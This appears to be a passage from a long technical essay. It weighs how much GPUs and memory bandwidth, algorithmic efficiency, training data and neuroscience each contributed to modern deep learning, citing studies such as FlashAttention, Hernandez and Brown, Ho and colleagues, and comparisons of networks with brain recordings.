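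| Bytes moved | 33.6 million | 41.9 million |
| Operations per byte | 1 | 410 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.015 microseconds | 7.6 microseconds |
| Time for moving the bytes | 4.2 microseconds | 5.2 microseconds |

The chip can do both kinds of work at the same time, so the slower one determines the total. Processing 512 vectors takes less than twice as long as processing one. With a single vector, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. (The example assumes that the weights come from the chip's main memory, as they usually must in a model with billions of them.)

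An efficient network therefore has to reuse each weight hundreds of times. Large batches are one way to do this. Another, as Cannell notes in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, is convolution, which reuses weights within a single image. A layer that applies 64 3 × 3 filters to a 56 × 56 image with 64 channels has 36,864 weights and uses each one at 3,136 positions. Even one image then allows about 260 operations per byte. LeCun adopted weight sharing in 1989, long before anyone trained networks on GPUs, so convolution's good fit with the hardware was partly luck.

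Convolution needs an input that looks much the same everywhere, and Cannell points out that planning and language have no image to slide a filter across. The transformer instead reuses the same weights at each position in a sequence, so during training, 512 tokens of one text can serve as the 512 vectors in the table.

When writing an answer, however, a language model produces one token at a time, which brings it back to about one operation per byte. Companies therefore generate answers for many users together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. The users can't share keys and values this way, because each conversation has its own.

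### Methods designed for the chip

Several of the methods that make today's language models practical change how numbers move through the machine, and their designers describe them that way. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, produces the same result as earlier attention programs with fewer reads and writes to the GPU's main memory. Attention over n tokens produces n² scores. Earlier programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to apply softmax, wrote the new table, and read that back to average the values. FlashAttention calculates one block of scores at a time in a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and never stores the full table.

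A running total makes this possible, even though each softmax weight depends on a total over all the tokens. In the earlier example with "Dogs chase cats", the exponentials for updating "chase" were 4.11, 1 and 2.03. After the first two tokens, the total is 5.11 and the weighted sum of the values is (4.11, 1). The third token raises them to 7.14 and (6.14, 3.03). Dividing the sum by the total at the end gives (0.86, 0.42), the same answer as before.

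In a test with a model the size of GPT-2, FlashAttention did about 13% more arithmetic than the standard program because it recalculated some numbers instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and took 7 milliseconds instead of 42. Other researchers had proposed approximations to attention that needed far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues noted that many of them saved no time.

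**Keys and values.** A transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes. In 2019 Noam Shazeer let all the attention heads share one set of them, which cut the time to produce a token in a translation model from 46 to 3.8 microseconds with slightly lower quality. A compromise from 2023 lets groups of heads share. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 128 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, each with 128 entries, in 126 layers. At two bytes per entry, it stores

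126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

where one factor of 2 is for having both a key and a value. Without sharing, it would need 16 times as much. DeepSeek went further in 2024 by storing one compressed vector per layer, from which the model can recover what all the heads need. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70,000 bytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this comes to 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for the Llama model.

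Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to move, and chips can multiply them faster. In 2017, researchers at Baidu and Nvidia showed how to train with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. They kept a 32-bit copy of the weights because rounding to 16 bits can erase small updates. Near 1, numbers in their 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and that in tests on smaller models the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

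**Recurrence in a new form.** Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, from 2023, brings back a recurrent state of fixed size, so its memory does not grow with the text. Each number in the state follows a rule of the form

new state = a × old state + b

where a and b depend on the current input. Two steps can merge into one. If the first has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the second has a = 0.5 and b = 2, together they give 0.25 × old state + 2.5. Merging neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, lets a GPU cover 1,000 steps in about ten rounds, a procedure called a parallel scan. An ordinary recurrent network can't do this because it applies an activation function to its state at every step.

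Gu and Dao kept the state in fast memory during the scan and reported text generation about five times faster than with a transformer of similar size. But the scan could not use the GPU's special units for matrix multiplication. In Mamba-2, from 2024, they restricted a so that most of the work became matrix products. The restriction made the rule less flexible, but it made the central calculation two to eight times faster.

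### DeepSeek's designs for particular machines

DeepSeek has been unusually open about such trade-offs. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Because of American export rules, the H800's links to neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper of May 2025, explains how this affected the model. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The experts sit on different machines, and sending data between machines is slow, so V3 may choose experts for a token from at most four machines, even though the best eight might be spread across more. The paper ends with requests to chipmakers, including one for more precise addition in 8-bit calculations.

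In February 2025 DeepSeek proposed a form of attention that reads only selected parts of a long text. It selects blocks of neighbouring tokens because GPUs read continuous stretches of memory much faster than scattered items. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its forward calculation ran nine times faster than full attention. The model trained with it did about as well as one using full attention, or slightly better, on most tests.

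A January 2026 paper by DeepSeek and Peking University describes Engram, a method that gives a language model a large table with entries for short sequences of words. The text alone determines which entries the model will need, so the computer can fetch them early from ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper than a GPU's. Keeping a table with 100 billion numbers there slowed the model by less than 3%. A model with such a table beat one that had only experts when both had the same total size and used the same computation per token. The method is named after the neuroscientists' word for the physical trace of a memory, but it descends from the tables of word sequences that language engineers have used for decades.

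### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. She argues that these lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that increasingly specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. One of her examples is neural networks, which succeeded only once suitable hardware was available. Capsule networks, which ran poorly on GPUs, may still lack suitable hardware.

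It is much easier to show that a successful idea suited its machine than to show that a losing idea was just as good, because nobody has trained the losing idea at the same scale. The approximations to attention that reduced the number of operations without saving time are fairly good evidence for Hooker's argument, since they lost on speed for reasons specific to the chip. However, this does not show that they would have produced better language models.

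In 2023, Hooker and colleagues tested the software side of the argument by running functions from the main machine-learning libraries on different types of chip. Some libraries lost more than 40% of their key functions when moved to another type of chip, and many functions that still worked became much slower. In her late 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that extra compute now brings less predictable gains and that researchers should look harder at other ways to improve models.

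*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her idea to transformers, warning that chips optimised for them may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts many words at once and then revises them in several passes. Text diffusion is a doubtful example because it does more arithmetic for each weight it fetches than a model that writes one word at a time, so it can use a GPU well even for a single user. In 2025 the company Inception reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from a diffusion model on ordinary Nvidia chips. If transformers remain ahead, the reason may be their quality or their head start.

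Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, accepts Hooker's diagnosis and says current chips are tuned to the commercially important parts of deep networks, mainly large matrix multiplications. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends developing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, to help create a market for them. DeepSeek did something like this in August 2025, when it gave its V3.1 model a number format intended for forthcoming Chinese chips, though a university group has much less influence over what a chipmaker builds.

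### Why there were neural networks to speed up

Hardware can explain when neural networks succeeded and why they took a particular form, but it less clearly explains why researchers already had neural networks to run in 2009.

Explaining the success of neural networks takes both their fit to GPUs and Sutton's argument about methods that keep improving with computation. A supporter of the engineering account would say that GPUs are good at matrix multiplication, and that neural networks were one of many methods built from it. GPUs also sped up the main rival of neural networks, the support vector machine. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro, who later worked with Coates, and two colleagues at Berkeley trained support vector machines on a GPU 9 to 35 times faster than on a CPU. These programs classify an example by comparing it with stored ones, and in their usual form they may have to compare every training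 example with every other. That would be more than 700 billion pairs for the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet contest. Neural networks learn from a small batch at a time, so they could make better use of both the chips and the data.

Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the period before 2012, and some researchers kept working on them because they thought the brain must learn in a similar way. Hinton is the clearest example. From 2004 he led a Canadian research programme, "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception", which supported many of the researchers who later became prominent. On the brain account, without these researchers the chips might have arrived before anyone had the experience to train a deep network on them.

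It is hard to say how much later deep learning would have arrived without researchers' conviction about the brain. Statisticians had logistic regression, control engineers had the adjoint method, and Widrow and Hoff's signal filters already learned their weights. Someone with cheap GPUs and a lot of data would probably have tried stacking such units in layers. Cannell thinks a few thousand capable researchers need only a few years to learn to exploit a new generation of hardware. If so, conviction about the brain brought deep learning forward by years rather than decades.

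### Are chips becoming more like brains?

Cannell divides the history of computing into a serial era, a parallel era that began in the early 2000s, and a coming neuromorphic era in which memory and arithmetic sit together, as they do in a synapse. He thinks the brain already has the design that this progression leads to, so he does not treat chips as a force that pulls networks away from the brain.

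So far, the balance between arithmetic and memory has mostly moved the other way. Nvidia's published figures for its own chips show the trend:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Trillion bytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (32-bit) | 2010 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 8 |
| P100 (16-bit) | 2016 | 21 | 0.73 | 29 |
| V100 (16-bit) | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| A100 (16-bit) | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
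| H100 (16-bit) | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (16-bit) | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.00 | 281 |

Cannell estimates that a synapse or an old CPU would have a ratio close to 1. GPUs have moved away from this, but he expects the next kind of chip to reverse the trend. The ratio did stop rising between the H100 and the B200, and some companies build chips that hold all the weights next to the arithmetic units. In 2022 Cannell thought the best-known of these chips, made by Cerebras, had room only for networks the size of an insect's or lizard's brain. Cerebras has since spread larger models over several chips, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy a large amount of computing from it, mainly to produce answers faster.

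Chips also calculate with shorter numbers than they used to, and the B200 can use 4-bit numbers. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from synapse sizes that a synapse in a rat's hippocampus can store about 4.7 bits. The two figures are strikingly similar, but chip designers did not choose 4 bits because of this estimate.

Cannell treats the direction of chip development as evidence that physics leads to brain-like computation. The early history does not support this, since chipmakers developed GPUs to draw images for video games. From 2017, when the V100 gained special units for the matrix products in neural networks, chipmakers had a commercial reason to favour such networks. Cannell himself notes that nearly all the demand for chips that combine memory and arithmetic comes from people who want to run large networks. If chips come to suit neural networks better, the reason may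 simply be that chipmakers are meeting this demand.

Part of his argument does not depend on what customers run. Fetching data from distant memory uses more energy, so chipmakers have a physical reason to put memory and arithmetic closer together, whatever the program. But such a chip can also run a transformer with no loops and no spikes, and Cerebras's customers mostly use its chips for that.

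## Measuring the shares: efficiency studies and citation counts

Chips and methods improved over the same years, so the history of hardware alone can't show how much each contributed. Several research groups have tried to measure this. Others have counted how often AI papers cite neuroscience, which is a more direct but cruder test of whether deep learning advanced by reverse-engineering the brain.

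### Effective compute

The efficiency studies ask how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If a method from 2020 needs a tenth of the operations that a method from 2015 needed, its algorithmic efficiency is ten times as high, and the same chips go ten times as far. Multiplying this efficiency by the number of operations actually performed gives the effective compute:

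effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that in one year physical compute grows 5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, from 1 to 15. If one counts compute first, it raises the total from 1 to 5, and algorithms raise it from 5 to 15, so algorithms seem to supply 10 of the 14 units gained. If one counts algorithms first, they raise the total only from 1 to 3, and compute seems to supply the other 12 units.

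Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies log 5 / log 15, or about 59%, and algorithms supply the other 41%. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. Compute contributes 4 units in one order and 12 in the other, an average of 8, or 57% of the 14.

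Physical compute grows when chips get faster, when companies buy more of them, or when they run them for longer. A large share for compute therefore supports Sutton's argument for methods that can use more computation, but it does not show that anyone designed a network around the limits of a chip.

### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI retrained image networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues' winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have become 11 times as efficient.

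The factor of 44 depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. For the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

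They also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on their measure grew 25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 80% of the total growth. If chips had improved at the pace of Moore's law, they would explain only a factor of 8 of the 300,000-fold increase. Chips for neural networks improved faster than that, but most of the increase still came from using more of them for longer.

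Hernandez and Brown think 25 is probably too low, because their measurements start with AlexNet and leave out whatever made AlexNet possible. Earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. This matters for the brain account because AlexNet already had artificial neurons, convolution and rectifiers. Any contribution neuroscience made to those is part of the starting point, so the 44 excludes it.

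### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a statistical method instead of retraining old networks. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a known regularity, or scaling law:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They also assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of text more effective by a fixed percentage every year. They then looked for the percentages that best matched the 231 results.

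Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, a trend of this kind implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms, compared with roughly a million-fold from physical compute, which makes compute's share about 58% on a logarithmic scale. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in predictions to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to algorithms. For the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, the share from algorithms was about 7%.

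Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and in the statistical model all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that the laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods, which would make the two hard to separate in the data. Correcting for this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

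A study from December 2025 covers more kinds of task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b reflects the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

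Small differences in k change the annual factor a lot because k appears inside an exponential. The Llama 2 models alone gave a k of 0.20 and an annual factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that 0.1 to 0.5 of this would have come without any extra compute. Better methods and data could therefore account for anywhere from under a fifth to about nine tenths of the gain.

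*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months. One of them is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical studies, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his personal best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

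Ho finds it hard to believe that his own estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, measures new algorithms. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

### When a method's advantage grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which algorithms mattered by swapping out parts of a small transformer one at a time: its activation function, normalization, position encoding, learning-rate schedule and optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights). Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference in efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold. Making all the changes together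 gave only 7.9-fold, which suggests that their effects partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap between a gain of 7.9 and one of 22,000 to the size of the networks. At a modest level of performance, their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, but at a better level it needed 29 times as much. A transformer with the older components, by contrast, trailed the modern one by about the same factor at every size they tested.

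They also considered how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. The cost of following the older advice rises with the size of the budget. Extended to the compute levels of 2023, the estimates are:

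| Change | Reduction in compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together they come to about 3,360-fold, which still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

If a method's advantage grows with scale, no calculation can cleanly separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. Suppose a new method is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute at 10¹⁸ operations and a 100-fold increase at 10²² operations. A developer who adopts the method and also moves from 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations increases effective compute a million-fold, whereas the extra operations alone would have increased it 10,000-fold. The method contributes a factor of 10, or 17% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, if the developer adopts it before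 scaling up, and a factor of 100, or 33%, if the developer adopts it afterward. Taking logarithms no longer removes the dependence on order, because a factor of 10 appears only when both changes happen.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixtures of experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

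These results need checking on larger networks. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the table extends the trends by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. In their model, the two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain if the difference between the trends is 25% larger or smaller.

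All these studies count operations, not time, so they understate the kind of progress behind the engineering account, which comes from fitting a method to a chip. The 352-fold gain is per operation, so it excludes the transformer's better use of GPUs. Methods that only reduce data movement show no gain by this measure. FlashAttention would count as a slight loss of efficiency, since it does more arithmetic to finish sooner.

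### Data as a third contributor

Neither the 22,000-fold nor the 6-fold estimate separates better algorithms from better training data, because cleaner text also lets a model reach the same performance with less compute.

The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition depended on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They found candidate pictures with internet search engines and, as the collection grew to about 14 million, paid some 49,000 online workers to check what the pictures showed. Neither a faster chip nor a better network could have supplied the labels. In a 2022 statistical study of image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attributed 10–30% of the progress to larger datasets, 30–55% to compute and 25–70% to algorithms.

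Psychology influenced ImageNet. Its categories came from WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning, which the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in the 1980s. Li writes in her memoir that another psychologist, Irving Biederman, also helped convince her that computers needed far more categories to learn from, through his estimate that people can recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. This is inspiration from research on the mind, although it shaped the training data and not the network.

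For language models, the web replaced the paid workers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the two kinds of improvement directly. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier picked from the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

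On ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. They put the gain from both changes together at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

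The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so its result may not hold at larger scales. Patel and Han themselves suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They add that much work on model design since 2019 kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot measure.

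Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' comparisons to estimate that better data produced at most a threefold gain, but they left the figure out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, agrees with Patel and Han, though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. According to Epoch AI's summary, he bases part of his argument on the move from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models.

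Such text blurs the line between data and compute, because some of what counts as better data is the product of earlier compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model.

### How much of the algorithms' share belongs to neuroscience?

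Most of the algorithms in these studies came from outside neuroscience, so a large share for algorithms would not by itself support the brain account. In the estimates for language models, 72% of the gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and another 16% from fitting curves to training results. Neither step relied on a finding about the brain. Of the smaller changes, only the activation function has a documented link with neuroscience, and changing it made little difference.

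The image networks are less clear-cut. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparse connections, batch normalization, residual connections, automated design and a better choice of network size. The first big step was GoogLeNet, a 2014 Google network that needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Its designers wrote that they had followed the "Hebbian principle", which holds that units that are active together should connect. They also relied on a mathematical argument for sparse networks, but built theirs from dense blocks because the hardware of the time handled sparse calculations badly. Biology, mathematics and hardware all influenced the design, and the 4.3-fold reduction does not measure how much each contributed.

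Another way to measure the shares is to examine the components of a whole language model. OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in late 2024, suits this because the institute published its weights, training data and recipe. Patel and Han use it to represent public methods as of 2025.

| Component of OLMo 2 | Origin | Relation to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of artificial neurons | Simplified models of nerve cells | Inspiration |
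| Backpropagation | Control theory and numerical analysis | Possible convergence |
| Attention | Machine translation, then a redesign that suited GPUs | Possible convergence |
| Residual connections | Analysis of shrinking gradients | Later comparison |
| Root-mean-square normalization | Statistics, then simplification to save time | Possible convergence |
| Gated activation function | Automated search and trial and error | Indirect, through the rectifier |
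| Rotary position encoding | Geometry | None known |
| Extra steps to stabilise training | Trial and error | None known |
| AdamW optimizer | Statistics and optimization theory | None known |
| Tokenizer | Data compression | None known |
| Reinforcement learning after the main training | Psychology, control theory and statistics | Inspiration, from psychology |

Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the product of a query and a key reflects the distance between their tokens. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent slopes. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols, a technique Philip Gage published in 1994 for compressing files.

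Larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3 add mixtures of experts, which have a faint link with the brain. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues developed the idea in 1991. In one of their tests, networks divided the tasks of recognising an object and locating it, which the visual cortex also seems to handle in partly separate pathways. Google's researchers revived the method in 2017 to add weights without adding much computation.

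Only two rows of the table show clear inspiration, but counting rows treats every component as equally important. Rotary encoding, for example, is an optional improvement to a network that couldn't exist without artificial neurons.

### What AI papers cite

Morgan Frank and colleagues used a large database of academic papers to trace the references in AI research from the 1950s to the late 2010s. They found that modern AI papers refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) cites this work as evidence that neuroscience is no longer the main guide for AI research. The finding is consistent with Zador and colleagues' complaint that neuroscience and AI now exchange ideas less often.

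"No longer" suggests that neuroscience was once the main guide, which the study does not clearly establish. Frank and colleagues name philosophy, geography and art as fields that early AI researchers cited heavily. Their figures also cover all of AI, and for much of the period most AI researchers worked on symbolic programs rather than neural networks. In 2018, Dominique Cardon and colleagues used citations to trace the rivalry between these two camps, but those citations show which camp was gaining influence, not where its ideas came from.

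Research on natural language processing has since become more inward-looking. In 2023, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues examined about 77,000 papers in the field. Their index of how widely these papers cite other fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Psychology and mathematics each received less than 3% of the citations.

Citation counts understate the influence of old ideas, as the low figure for mathematics shows. All of these networks learn using calculus, but nobody cites Leibniz for the chain rule. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Researchers who use artificial neurons today rarely cite McCulloch and Pitts. Work outside neuroscience, such as that of the control engineers of the 1950s, is undercited for the same reason, so missing citations do not favour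 the brain account in particular.

Citation counts can also overstate the influence of neuroscience. DeepMind's second Atari paper added references on the hippocampus in connection with experience replay, which a count would treat as a new influence although the algorithm had hardly changed. Some references only support a passing comparison. In a paper about how deep learning spreads through science, Bianchini and colleagues cite Hassabis and colleagues for the remark that a network's units are vaguely similar to biological neurons.

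A more useful count would separate citations that explain a design choice from those that provide background or an analogy. Glorot and colleagues referred to the firing rates of neurons to argue for a particular activation function, so those references would count for a good deal. Large citation studies seldom attempt this distinction because someone would have to read the papers.

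## Evidence from comparing trained networks with brains

Citations show what researchers read, but a network can end up working like a brain even if its designers never read any neuroscience. Neuroscientists look for such similarities by comparing the activity inside trained networks with recordings of brain activity in animals and people.

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell relies heavily on comparisons between trained networks and brains. He writes that large networks become nearly complete models of parts of the brain, in some cases explaining almost everything in the recordings except noise. He says the match generally improves as networks get larger and perform better. He attributes the match to an objective that the networks and the cortex share, which is to predict what comes next, such as the next word.

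### How the comparison works

An experimenter shows a set of images to an animal and records how strongly each neuron responds, then runs the same images through a trained network and stores the outputs of all the units in one layer. For each neuron, a linear regression finds the weighted sum of units that best reproduces its responses to most of the images, so no single unit has to behave like the neuron. The experimenter keeps those weights fixed and uses them to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images.

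In a hypothetical example, a weighted sum of the outputs of a layer's two units predicts how many spikes one neuron fires. For three images, the units' outputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the neuron fires 3, 1 and 4 spikes. Weights of 3 and 1 fit these responses exactly. For three new images, the outputs are (2, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), so the predictions are 7, 2 and 5 spikes. If the neuron instead fires 6, 4 and 3 spikes, the correlation between prediction and response is about 0.56.

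Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. Experimenters therefore estimate the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, from repeated presentations or from how well other people's recordings predict one person's. If the ceiling is 0.8, the example network's correlation of 0.56 is 70% of it. Some studies square both correlations to get a share of the variance, which turns the same result into about 50%, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

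### Visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, studied the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects, and V4, which supplies most of IT's cortical input. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second, while recording from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

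The researchers compared the IT recordings with thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in their number of layers and other settings. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks selected for accuracy. The best of the networks selected for accuracy predicted the responses as well as networks selected to predict them, even though selecting for accuracy used no neural data.

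Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network with four layers, which recognised objects about as well as a classifier that used the recorded IT activity. It explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer was the best match for V4, at 51.7%. HMAX, a model designed to explain higher visual areas, was much worse at both recognising objects and predicting neural activity. An imaginary observer who always knows the right category also predicted the IT neurons less well than the network did, so accuracy alone does not produce the match. The researchers concluded that the layered design matters too.

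The layered design of deep networks partly came from neuroscience, so that part of their match with the brain is not independent convergence. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the ideas behind such networks to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. In Collins's article *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*, Daniel Bear, a researcher in Yamins's group, also says the correspondence is not entirely a coincidence, because the visual system inspired the models, but he still finds it remarkably good.

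Whether a network's layers match the brain's visual areas in order depends partly on what the network is trained to do. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks of one design, trained on many tasks, with recordings from V4 and from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. For most tasks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

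### Language areas

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models, from simple tables of word vectors to transformers. Two of their three sets of recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and the third came from electrodes on the brain. The researchers used only recordings from parts of the brain that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

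GPT2-xl, the largest version of a model that OpenAI introduced in 2019, had the best scores overall:

| Recordings | People | Material | Noise ceiling (correlation) | Share of the ceiling GPT2-xl reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI while reading | 10 | 627 sentences | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes while reading | 5 | 52 sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI while listening | 5 | Stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

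The ceilings in the table are low. A model that fully reaches a ceiling of 0.32 has a correlation of 0.32 with the recordings, which corresponds to about 10% of their variation. For the electrodes, it is about 3%. The rest is noise or activity that differs from person to person, so we cannot tell from these recordings whether the model would match it. Schrimpf and colleagues cite a much higher ceiling, 0.82, for recordings from single sites in monkey IT. "Nearly all of the explainable variance" correctly describes the language result, but it covers much less of the brain's activity than it seems to.

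Several of their findings support Cannell. Larger models generally predicted the recordings better than smaller ones. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44 across models, while skill at judging grammar or comparing the meanings of sentences made no difference. The models that best predicted the recordings also tended to best predict how long 179 people took to read each word of a story. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction.

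Schrimpf and colleagues also found that GPT2-xl with random weights, before any training, reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. A shared objective cannot explain this score, because an untrained model has not learned to predict anything. The researchers suggested that the transformer's architecture might itself be somewhat brain-like, and compared the engineers' search for better designs to evolution.

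### Simpler explanations for the language scores

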